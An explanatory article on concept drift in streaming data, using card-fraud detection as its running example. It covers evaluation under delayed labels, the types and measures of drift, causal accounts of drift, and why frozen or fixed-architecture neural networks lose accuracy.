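# Concept drift in streaming data and why fixed deep networks degrade

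## Learning from a data stream with a neural network

Concept drift is change over time in the process that generates data. A model fitted to last year's data can predict badly on this year's, even though the model hasn't changed. The problem is most visible in data streams, such as card payments, where new examples keep arriving after a model goes into service.

A bank receives a stream of payment requests and tries to detect fraud from each payment's amount, time and merchant, and a summary of the cardholder's recent habits. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described how an industrial partner does this and studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were frauds. A classifier scores every authorised payment, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, at most 100 cards a day in the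 main experiments. Those calls give a few payments a label almost at once. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute strange payments. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

### The stream and its distribution

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive in time order and may never end. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define it as a mode of access to data in which the algorithm receives example t at step t, with no indication of which example will be the last. They point out that supervised learning involves at least two streams. One carries inputs that need a prediction, here the payments x. The other carries labelled pairs (x, y) for training, with y = 1 for fraud and y = 0 for genuine payments, and it always lags behind the first.

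Much of machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed. Every pair comes from one joint distribution P(X,Y), and no pair changes the odds of any other. On that assumption a model's error on held-out past data is a fair guide to its error on future data. Researchers call the joint distribution at a given time the concept. Concept drift is the failure of the word "identically": for two times s and t,

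$$P_s(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y).$$

Card payments drift because cardholders change their habits and fraudsters invent new attacks. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the detection system still catches them, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). Some changes alter which payments are fraudulent (real drift), while others alter only the mix of payments (virtual drift).

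Researchers disagree somewhat about which changes count as concept drift. Read and Žliobaitė reserve the term for unforeseeable change, so hotter weather every summer is part of the concept. A holiday shopping rush is not drift by that standard, yet Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list holiday spending as an example. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, require only that the distributions at two times differ. The looser definition seems more practical, since a predictable change will degrade a model that does not receive the date as an input just as an unpredictable one would.

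Examples in a stream are often not independent either. Thieves tend to use a stolen card more than once, so one fraud raises the odds of another soon after. This temporal dependence can occur even in a stream whose concept never changes.

### A feedforward network and its gradient step

A feedforward network computes its prediction in successive layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs the probability of fraud. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each.

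Suppose the bank describes a payment with 18 numbers and uses two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 64 units each. The first hidden layer has 18 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 1,216 adjustable numbers. The second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160, and the single output unit has 64 + 1 = 65. The whole network has 5,441 adjustable numbers, which people loosely call its weights and write together as θ. Its capacity is how rich a set of functions it can represent as those numbers vary, and VC dimension is one formal measure. Adding layers or widening them generally increases capacity.

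Training needs a loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big),$$

where f is the network's output and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

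In conventional training, an engineer stores a dataset, shuffles it, and takes gradient steps over all of it many times, until the error on held-out data stops falling. Shuffling makes each small batch a fair sample of the whole period the dataset covers. Online gradient descent instead takes one step on each example or small batch as it arrives and does not revisit it. The order of the examples now matters, because later steps can overwrite the effect of earlier ones. This overwriting is useful under drift, and the weights keep adjusting to new data as long as the learning rate stays above zero.

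Large networks are hard to train in a single pass over the data. Kulbach, Cazzonelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective of the Tutorial on Opportunities and Challenges*, compared networks with one and two hidden layers on the first 10,000 examples of an insect-classification stream with abrupt drifts. The deeper network's accuracy was much lower at the start, but given enough time on one concept it did about as well as the shallower one. Small networks can still be useful with a single pass. Kulbach and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on a stream of card transactions and flagged payments that it reproduced badly. With one hidden layer of 64 units, it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 46.67%, compared with 22.73% for a conventional online anomaly detector.

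Most research on data streams has used methods other than neural networks. Kulbach and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of software. Read and Žliobaitė suspect it is because networks are hard to tune while the stream runs, and because the benchmarks have too few features for deep networks to offer much advantage.

### Testing before training

A test set from one month measures performance on that month's concept. For a model that changes as the stream goes on, the usual method is prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, which Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, trace to work by Dawid in 1984. The model predicts on the next example, the evaluator scores the prediction, and only then does the model update on that example. After N examples the prequential error is

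$$E_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i, f_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i)\big),$$

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The subscript i−1 carries the idea: the prediction on example i uses the weights as they stood before the network trained on it, so every example serves once as a fresh test. Here are five invented payments.

| Payment | Prediction before update | True label | Error | Prequential error so far |
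|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine | genuine | 0 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | fraud | genuine | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | genuine | fraud | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | genuine | genuine | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | fraud | fraud | 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The result is 0.40, although the network got the last two payments right. A mean over the whole history never drops early errors and is slow to register new ones. After a million payments, a run of a thousand wrong predictions would raise it by at most about 0.001. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, therefore defend prequential error with a forgetting mechanism. One such mechanism is a sliding window, which gives an error of 1/3 over the last three payments. Another is a fading factor α, which multiplies the weight of every old error by α at each step. With α = 0.5, the five payments give an error of 0.375/1.9375,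 or about 0.19. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) uses "prequential" only for the versions that forget and calls the plain running mean "test-then-train".

Error rate is also a poor measure when one class is rare. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that labels every payment genuine has a prequential error of 0.002 but detects no fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore prefer to count how many of the cards investigators check each day are compromised.

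### Labels that arrive late

The calculation above assumed that the bank learns each payment's true label before the next payment arrives. In reality there is a label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true label. Awad and Sengar formalise this delay with a queue, where each payment waits with the prediction the model made when the payment arrived. When the label comes, the evaluator scores that prediction and the model trains on the payment and its label.

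Suppose each label comes two payments late. When payment 5 arrives, the network can have trained on payments 1 to 3 at most, rather than 1 to 4 with immediate labels. The error estimate also lags, because the bank knows only the first three outcomes. If the predictions were the same as in the table, the estimate would be 0.67, while the up-to-date figure is 0.40.

Label delays vary widely in practice. The example in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* trains on one week of simulated payments, leaves the next week as a gap for labels to arrive, and tests on the third. The handbook notes that a fixed week is simplistic, since some customers report fraud quickly and some frauds stay hidden for months. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits the wait. Labels in consumer credit take much longer, 12 to 36 months according to *Label-Free Detection of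 Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), because the lender has to wait for the loan to mature.

The delay can also depend on the label itself. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) uses about 6.5 million records from a bank that wanted to predict which newly added transfer accounts would receive fraudulent transfers. The bank identified most of the fraudulent accounts within a few days, but waited 30 days before labelling an account genuine. In such a stream, the most recent records that have labels are mostly frauds, so they do not represent the stream as a whole.

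Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on eight days of payments whose labels had all arrived after a seven-day wait. They compared it with an ideal forest, which no bank could build, trained on the latest seven days of payments with every label already in place. The ideal forest did better on all three of their measures. Because the two forests differed mainly in the age of their data, the result is decent evidence that the stream drifts and that stale labels hurt performance.

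Neural networks that learn from a stream can also face delayed labels. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies a setting in which a network at step t receives new inputs together with the labels for inputs from d steps earlier. The network may also train on the newer, unlabeled inputs, but the existing methods the paper tested for this struggled to make up for the missing labels.

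### Two meanings of "fixed"

People call a network "fixed" in two senses, and the possible responses to drift depend on which one applies. A frozen network keeps the same weights after training. A network with a fixed architecture keeps the depth and width its designer chose before training, whether or not its weights continue to change. Amekoe and colleagues describe one family of stream learners as models that can "update their weights or architecture" from a single example, which covers two quite different operations.

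If the bank freezes the 5,441 weights of its network, a given input gets the same score in June as in January. If fraudsters move to a kind of payment that used to be harmless, the network's scores for those payments become wrong and stay wrong. To fix this, the bank has to train the network further on recent labelled payments, and the delay in getting labels limits how soon that can help.

Suppose the bank keeps the architecture but takes a gradient step for every label that arrives. These steps change the function, but only to others that two hidden layers of 64 units can represent. If fitting a new concept requires a function outside that set, no sequence of gradient steps will reach it. The bank would then have to add units or layers, or use a larger network in which training determines how much of the network is used.

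Constant updating does not make up for a lack of capacity. Logistic regression is an extreme case, because it is in effect a network with no hidden layer and can only separate classes with a flat boundary. Amekoe and colleagues updated a logistic regression model by gradient steps after every example on several synthetic streams, with no label delay. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On a stream whose classes follow a flat boundary that keeps moving, it scored 94.9%, the best of thirteen models. On a stream with rule-like classes and abrupt drifts, it scored 58.3%, while XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that they retrained at intervals, scored 97.4%. The model kept learning on both drifting streams, which differed mainly in whether a flat boundary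 suited their classes. A network with hidden layers escapes this limit, but it is harder to say whether a network of realistic size runs short of capacity under drift.

Confusing the two senses of "fixed" leads to the wrong remedy. Adding layers does not help a network that is no longer trained, and retraining more often does not let a network learn functions that its architecture cannot represent.

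### Whether a stream requires online learning

Kulbach and colleagues repeat a common list of requirements for a stream learner. It should process one example at a time, inspect each one at most once, use limited time and memory, be ready to predict at any moment, and adapt to change. Online gradient descent fits these requirements very well, but learning from a stream does not necessarily require it.

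Read and Žliobaitė disagree, arguing that a stream determines how data reaches a system, and that what the system does with the data afterwards is a separate choice. Their strongest argument is that learning from each example immediately requires its label immediately, and labels rarely arrive that quickly outside forecasting, where the passage of time reveals the answer. They also doubt that storage is as big an obstacle as people assume, because a device that can hold a model and a test example can almost certainly hold some training examples too. The card stream supports their view, since the bank has to keep each payment until its label arrives. Amekoe and colleagues note that the law requires banks to store transactions for several months anyway.

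Updating quickly matters most when a concept is new. The first example of a concept provides all the model's information about it, while the thousandth adds roughly one part in a thousand, so a short delay in learning from it does little harm. Immediate updating can also be dangerous. Read and Žliobaitė recall a chatbot that Microsoft had to shut down within hours, after it had absorbed abusive remarks from its users.

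In *A Historical Context for Data Streams*, Žliobaitė and Read (2023) find the single-pass rule in a 2003 list by Domingos and Hulten, who reasoned that a system facing very large volumes of data might not have time to revisit old records. Žliobaitė and Read conclude that the rule began as a sensible wish rather than a hard constraint.

Without the rule, an engineer chooses τ, the number of new examples between updates, and ℓ, the number of stored examples used in each update. Online learning is the case τ = ℓ = 1. A bank that retrains every day on the last eight days of labelled payments uses each payment in eight training runs, and each run may pass over the data many times.

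The bank-transfer data give this position some support. In all eight months of the test, the best retrained version of XGBoost beat Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of trees that learns example by example and replaces trees when it detects drift. Retraining each month on the latest three months of labels worked best on average. Retraining on only the latest month did worse on average than training once on three months and never updating, probably because fewer than one record in a thousand was fraudulent and a single month held too few frauds. These were all tree models, so the results are evidence about the schedule of learning but don't show how a neural network would have performed.

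Read and Žliobaitė expect any model trained only once to go out of date eventually, and they accept that online learning may be useful where concepts change fast and old examples soon lose their value.

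## The kinds of concept drift and how they are measured

How best to update a model depends on what has changed and how quickly. Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

Most names for drift refer to the factor that changes. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. A change in class proportions is a change in P(Y).

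### Which factor changes

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 10,000 are for gift cards. Fraudsters make 110 of the gift-card payments and 90 of the others, so 0.2% of all payments are fraudulent. For simplicity, X records only whether a payment is for a gift card. The table compares the original month with four possible later ones.

| What happens | Gift cards' share of payments | Fraud rate on gift cards | Fraud rate on other payments | Gift cards' share of frauds | Overall fraud rate |
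|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.2% |
| New customers buy more gift cards | 30% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 0.4% |
| A new scam uses gift cards | 10% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Fraudsters double their attempts | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 55% | 0.4% |
| Genuine customers triple their gift-card purchases | 24.9% | 0.37% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.17% |

The new customers cause virtual drift, because each kind of payment is as risky as before. The scam causes real drift without changing P(X). It also affects only some inputs, which *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls subconcept drift. The overall fraud rate doubles in both cases, so a bank that tracked only that rate could not distinguish them.

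When fraudsters double their attempts without changing what they buy, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)/P(X), so the fraud rate on each kind of payment also roughly doubles. The change in class proportions is therefore also real drift. Such overlap is unavoidable because P(Y) is the sum of P(x)P(Y|x) over all inputs x and, as Webb and colleagues point out, cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does.

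The rush of genuine gift-card purchases also fits two labels. P(X) changes because people buy more gift cards, and P(Y|X) changes because any one gift-card payment is now less likely to be fraud. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses holiday spending to illustrate real drift and new fraud tactics to illustrate virtual drift. The opposite labels seem more natural, but the choice may reflect the fact that either event can change both P(X) and P(Y|X), a combination the paper calls mixed drift.

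A new class can also appear. If the bank sorts frauds by method, account takeover becomes a new class when criminals first use it against the bank's customers. P(Y=y) for that class rises from zero. If some of the new frauds look like payments that the bank already receives, P(Y|X) must have changed for those payments. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) instead groups new and vanishing classes with changes in class proportions. A separate name is useful in practice because a classifier with no output for a class can never predict it.

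Distinguishing real from virtual drift is useful despite how much they overlap, because some drift can be detected without labels and some cannot. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) argued that the distinction is not essential in practice, because P(Y|X) depends on P(X|Y). But *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) points out that a change in P(X) shows up in unlabelled data, whereas real drift without a change in P(X) does not. The bank could notice its new customers within days, but it would learn about the gift-card scam only as labels arrived. The two kinds also differ in their effect on a model's accuracy.

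### Where the terms came from

Žliobaitė credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. Their example was a fox that must revise its idea of prey as rabbits' coats turn brown in summer and lose the brown in winter. They wanted to know how a learner can tell drift from noise. A low barometer reading only sometimes precedes rain, so one failed forecast could be noise or a sign that the old rule no longer holds.

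In early work on concept drift, a concept was usually a rule that defines a category. In *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), Schlimmer and Granger changed the rule twice while their program, STAGGER, learned to classify simple objects. The positive examples were first red and squarish, then small or circular, and finally blue or green. STAGGER's performance fell right after each change, but it found all three rules. Later authors defined a concept as a joint distribution of inputs and labels instead. Webb and colleagues explain that a rule from inputs to labels cannot describe the common case where two examples have the same inputs but different labels.

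*Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (Widmer and Kubat, 1993) distinguished real from virtual drift, but used "virtual" in a different sense. Real drift was a change in the world, such as a change in what people consider modern music. Virtual drift occurred only in the computer's model of the world, and could arise because the inputs left out a relevant feature or the training examples came in a skewed order.

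*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1994) also attributed drift to missing features, in the form of a "hidden context" that the learner cannot observe. For example, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Another example was a system that learned to recognise overloaded computers from the lengths of processor and disk queues. The right rule depended on the mix of jobs, which the system could not observe.

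The term "virtual drift" later took on several meanings. Gama and colleagues list definitions from the literature, including one in which virtual drift moves the decision boundary and another in which it doesn't affect the target concept. The term now usually means a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) the same, though some authors apply it to any change in P(X), even when P(Y|X) also changes. Webb and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a change in P(X) alone "pure covariate drift".

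### The course of drift over time

Researchers also classify drift by how one concept replaces another. In abrupt drift, the stream switches from the old concept, P_a, to the new one, P_b, instantly or almost instantly. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently.

In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a while, and the new one becomes steadily more common:

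$$P_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,P_a + \alpha_t\,P_b,$$

where α rises from 0 to 1. Someone who reads property news may lose interest in houses and begin to prefer holiday homes, but keep returning to the old topic for some time.

In incremental drift, the stream passes through intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) distinguishes incremental drift, where the concept's parameters move, from gradual drift, where each example comes at random from one of two concepts.

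For example, an input might have a mean of 0 before the drift and 4 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 both times. Halfway through incremental drift, its values cluster around 2, whereas halfway through gradual drift, half cluster around 0 and half around 4. The mean is 2 in both cases, but the variance is 1 under incremental drift and 5 under gradual drift.

Authors do not use "gradual" and "incremental" consistently. In 2010 Žliobaitė found that authors used "gradual" both for alternation between concepts and for a long series of small changes, and proposed keeping it for alternation. Many later works use it that way, including *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025). But according to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), some authors treat incremental drift as a subtype of gradual drift.

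Webb and colleagues use another scheme. They call drift gradual if the distribution never changes by more than a set amount within a set period, and incremental if the distribution moves steadily away from the old concept and towards the new one. They call alternation between concepts "probabilistic drift". These categories can overlap. If α rises smoothly, the distribution P_t changes in small steps even though each example comes from one of two very different concepts. That stream is gradual, incremental and probabilistic under Webb and colleagues' definitions, but only gradual under Žliobaitė's.

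The mismatch has caused some confusion. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) cites Webb and colleagues for its list of types, yet defines gradual drift as oscillation between concepts. Khan and Sadaoui define it as a mixture of old and new, but one of their examples is machinery that slowly deteriorates, which is much closer to the worn sensor. Readers comparing results on "gradual drift" should check how each experiment generated its data.

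Recurring drift brings back an earlier concept. The return can be seasonal or irregular, as when a person uses a phone app differently at home and at work. Recurring drift can also be abrupt, gradual or incremental, since "recurring" describes only which concept comes next. An old model may become useful again when its concept returns. FLORA3, a program that Widmer and Kubat built in 1993, stored its earlier concept descriptions and re-evaluated them when it detected possible drift.

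All these labels depend on the time scale. Webb and colleagues call drift abrupt if the transition lasts no longer than a limit δ that the user chooses. A change that takes an afternoon is abrupt in monthly sales figures but slow in a stream with thousands of payments a minute.

### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

Numbers can describe drift more precisely than labels. Webb and colleagues start from a distance D(t,u) between the concepts at times t and u, and define four quantities:

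$$\text{Magnitude}_{t,u} = D(t,u), \qquad \text{Duration}_{t,u} = u-t,$$

$$\text{PathLen}_{t,u} = \lim_{n\to\infty}\big[D(s_0,s_1)+D(s_1,s_2)+\dots+D(s_{n-1},s_n)\big], \qquad s_k = t+\tfrac{k}{n}(u-t),$$

$$\text{Rate}_t = \lim_{n\to\infty} n\,D\!\left(t-\tfrac{1}{2n},\; t+\tfrac{1}{2n}\right).$$

Drift magnitude is the distance between the data distributions at only the start and end of a period. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive distributions as the period is divided into ever smaller steps. Rate is the speed of change at one moment, and the average rate is path length divided by duration. The same formulas work for P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) alone.

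Webb and colleagues leave the choice of D open, but they use the Hellinger distance in their own experiments. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It is the same in both directions, and the distance from one concept to another never exceeds the total distance by way of a third. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals

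$$H = \sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

Suppose X is the logarithm of the payment amount, scaled so that σ = 1. Its mean rises steadily from 0 to 2 over ten days, then falls back to 0 at the same rate over the next ten. The drift magnitude over the first ten days is √(1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 0.63. Over all twenty days it is 0, because the starting and ending distributions are the same.

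For a small change ε in the mean, the exponential is close to 1 − ε²/8, so H is close to |ε|/√8. The mean travels a total distance of 4, so the path length is 4/√8 = √2, or about 1.41.

| Period | Magnitude | Duration | Path length | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 10 | 0.63 | 10 days | 0.71 | 0.071 per day |
| Days 10 to 20 | 0.63 | 10 days | 0.71 | 0.071 per day |
| Days 0 to 20 | 0 | 20 days | 1.41 | 0.071 per day |

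A model trained around day 10 would have learned from noticeably larger payments than it later received. A bank that compared only day 0 with day 20 would miss this change.

A path length slightly above the magnitude does not prove that the drift changed direction. In the example, the mean moves in one direction for the first ten days, but the path length is 0.71 and the magnitude 0.63. Webb and colleagues write that the two are equal when drift is monotone, but this is true only if distances along the route add up exactly, and Hellinger distances generally do not.

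With real data, an analyst has to estimate these distributions from samples, so *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) compares intervals of time instead of single moments. In the example, exact estimates at days 0, 10 and 20 would give a path length of at most about 1.25. Shorter steps capture more of the path but leave fewer examples for each estimate, and sampling error then inflates the measured distance. Drift detection that uses windows has the same problem.

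"Rate" also has a second meaning. In the theoretical work that Widmer and Kubat review, the rate of drift is how often the concept changes, and the extent of drift is the probability that two successive concepts disagree about a random example. A concept that changes rarely but completely has a low rate in this sense, although its rate by the formula above is infinite at the moment of change.

Webb and colleagues suggest refining the old model after a small abrupt drift and considering starting again after a large one. The magnitude of drift in P(X,Y) seems too crude to guide this choice on its own. A large change in the mix of customers may leave a model's rules valid, while a new scam that affects one payment in a thousand may barely change P(X,Y). Measuring drift in P(X) and P(Y|X) separately helps, but it does not reveal the cause of the drift.

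### What caused the change

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by the part of the data-generating process that changed. They describe the process with a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_i).$$

Here pa stands for the direct causes, or "parents", and U for the noise. Their classification has five kinds of drift:

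- Exogenous drift changes the distribution of a variable that has no causes within the model.
- Endogenous drift changes the function that produces a variable from its causes.
- Target drift is endogenous drift in the label's own function.
- Confounder drift changes a variable that influences both an input and the label.
- Structural drift adds or removes a causal link, as when a new tax begins to affect demand that used to depend only on price.

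Different causes can have the same effect on P(X,Y). Barboza and colleagues discuss medical treatment, where the severity of a disease may change across patients or a drug may lose its effect as resistance develops. These causes could be hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient received a drug (X) and whether the patient recovered (Y), but not how severe the case was. Doctors give the drug to half of the mild cases and half of the severe ones.

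| | Before | More severe cases | Drug resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of severe cases | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Recovery, mild cases with the drug | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Recovery, severe cases with the drug | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Recovery, all cases with the drug | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery without the drug, mild or severe | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In both scenarios, half of the patients receive the drug, and their recovery rate falls from 70% to 50%. The recovery rate without the drug stays at 20%. P(X,Y) is therefore the same in both scenarios, and no statistical test on the recorded data could distinguish the two causes.

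But the hospital should respond differently to each cause. If there are more severe cases, the drug still doubles a severe patient's chance of recovery, so doctors should keep prescribing it. Recording severity would also help, because a model with severity as an input would have stayed correct throughout. If resistance has developed, the drug no longer helps severe patients. The hospital needs another treatment for them, and even a model that included severity would need retraining.

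This example also suggests a limit to Barboza and colleagues' claim that similar shifts may require "fundamentally different adaptation strategies". If the hospital only wants to predict recovery from X, it would replace 70% with 50% under either cause. The cause matters when someone has to choose a treatment, decide what to measure, or judge which parts of a model are still valid.

This case is hard to classify using the older terms. Severity has no cause within the model, so a change in it is exogenous drift, which Barboza and colleagues match to the classical category of virtual drift. But severity is missing from X, so the change alters P(Y|X) and is real drift by the usual definition. By the 1993 definition it would be virtual, since the drug works as before and the apparent drift comes from a missing feature. If doctors also gave the drug more often to severe patients, severity would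 be a confounder, and P(X) would change too.

Barboza and colleagues tested whether different causes of drift can be distinguished in data. They generated streams of 20,000 examples from three causal models, with a drift every 2,000 examples, and separately measured changes in the inputs and in a classifier's estimate of P(Y|X). Target drift changed only the estimate. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift changed both measures, and structural drift had varying effects. The two measures can therefore help identify target drift, but they do not reliably separate the other kinds.

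Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone may not identify the cause, particularly when a confounder is hidden, and suggest collecting data from interventions as one remedy. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) defines a cause in terms of intervention. A set of features explains a drift if controlling those features alone would have the same effect as turning back time. Sometimes better records are enough without an intervention. For example, a hospital that had recorded severity from the start could compare recovery within each severity group and see whether the drug had stopped working.

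## How a frozen network loses accuracy

A frozen network computes the same function every day, so its accuracy can change only if the data change. Its risk at time t is its expected loss on an example from the current distribution:

$$R_t(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(y,f_\theta(x))\big]=\int P_t(x)\,r_t(x)\,dx.$$

Here r_t(x) is the expected loss at input x, which depends on P_t(Y|X).

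### Where the extra risk comes from

The change in risk between times s and t splits into two parts:

$$R_t-R_s=\int\big[P_t(x)-P_s(x)\big]\,r_s(x)\,dx+\int P_t(x)\,\big[r_t(x)-r_s(x)\big]\,dx.$$

The first integral is the effect of a change in the inputs, and it is positive when inputs move towards regions where the network was already less accurate. The second is the effect of real drift, and it is positive when the learned answer becomes wrong at inputs that still occur, including ones the network used to classify well. Both terms matter when P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, which *Recent Advances in Concept Drift Adaptation Methods for Deep Learning* (2022) describes as more common than either change alone.

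The gift-card example from the previous section shows each term separately. If the only input is whether a payment is for a gift card, the rule with the fewest errors labels every payment genuine, so its error rate equals the fraud rate of 0.2%. New customers raise gift cards' share of payments from 10% to 30%, which makes the first term 0.2 × 1.1% − 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.2 points. The gift-card scam instead raises the fraud rate among gift-card payments from 1.1% to 3.1%, which makes the second term 0.1 × (3.1% − 1.1%) = 0.2 points.

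Retraining would not reduce the error in either case, because labelling every payment genuine is still the best available rule. A rise in risk is therefore not proof that a network is out of date. To separate the two problems, let R*_t be the lowest risk that any weights could achieve at time t with the same architecture. Then

$$R_t(\theta)=R^*_t+\big[R_t(\theta)-R^*_t\big].$$

R*_t measures how hard the current data are, and the bracket is the excess risk that better weights could remove.

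Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, make a similar separation by dividing an old model's accuracy on new data by the accuracy of a model trained on the new period. A network that classifies satellite images kept at least 60% of the up-to-date model's accuracy for 5.1 years on average, in tests that extended up to six years ahead. The 60% threshold is lenient, because few operators would accept a loss of that size.

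Harder data can account for much of a decline in accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector on four successive windows of data. The detector was an isolation forest, an ensemble of trees that flags unusual examples. Without updates, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained version fell from 0.30 to 0.22, so it scored only 0.02 higher in the last window.

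### A boundary that moves

Suppose x₀ and x₁ are independent standard normal inputs, and the label is positive when x₀ + x₁ > 0. A network learns this rule perfectly, and an engineer then freezes the network. The true boundary later moves to x₀ + x₁ = b, with b > 0, while the input distribution stays the same.

The network now errs exactly when 0 < x₀ + x₁ ≤ b. The sum of the inputs is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so dividing it by √2 gives a standard normal variable. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that variable, the error is

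$$P(0<x_0+x_1\le b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2}\right)-0.5.$$

The error rate is about 0.14 at b = 0.5, 0.26 at b = 1 and 0.42 at b = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as b grows. The network now misclassifies every example in the strip between the two boundaries, all of which it used to classify correctly. The whole error is excess risk, since a network with the new boundary would make no mistakes. The architecture is adequate, because subtracting b from the sum before the final decision would eliminate the error.

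### Inputs that move

If the input distribution shifts but the boundary stays at x₀ + x₁ = 0, a perfect classifier remains perfect because its expected loss is zero at every input.

A real network learns the boundary only where it has data. Suppose a network is correct wherever x₀ and x₁ differ by at most 4, but outputs "positive" everywhere else. With the original inputs, only about 0.5% of examples fall outside this band. Half of those are positive and so classified correctly, which leaves an error of about 0.2%. A training set of 1,000 examples would contain about five from outside the band, which is little evidence for correcting the fault. If the mean of x₀ then rises to 2 and the mean of x₁ falls to −2, half of all examples lie outside the band and the error rises to 25%. This shift is almost as harmful as moving the true boundary by b = 1, even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

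Virtual drift needs a different remedy, because old examples are still correct and the network only needs more examples from the new region. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) concludes that, for some flexible kinds of model, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, virtual drift cannot change which model is best, so there is no need to discard old training data. A less flexible model may have to change. For example, if the true boundary is a curve and the model can only draw a straight line, the best line depends on which part of the curve the inputs lie near.

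### Weaknesses specific to networks

Gradient descent strengthens any feature that lowers the training loss, even if that feature predicts the label only during the training period. Held-out data from the same period cannot reveal the problem. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, looked for such features in networks that classify American high-school portraits by sex. They trained on photographs up to a given year and mapped which pixels most affected the output for later portraits. In a convolutional network, which builds features from small patches of an image, the influential pixels narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes when the training cutoff moved from 1950 to 1970. They argue that such precise features are useful within a period but are the first to fail as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. The maps suggest, but don't prove, that those features caused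 the later errors.

Some malware uses an algorithm to generate the domain names through which it communicates, and security software learns to detect these names from patterns in their spelling. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors on domains from years after their training data, up to 2025. The share of malicious domains they missed rose sharply over time, and even detectors trained on 2023 data got worse within one or two years.

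Such failures are hard to classify as either virtual or real drift. If hair length stops indicating sex, a person looking at the whole portrait may still give the same answer as before. P(Y|X) is then the same for the full image, but the relation between the label and hair length, the feature the network relies on, has changed.

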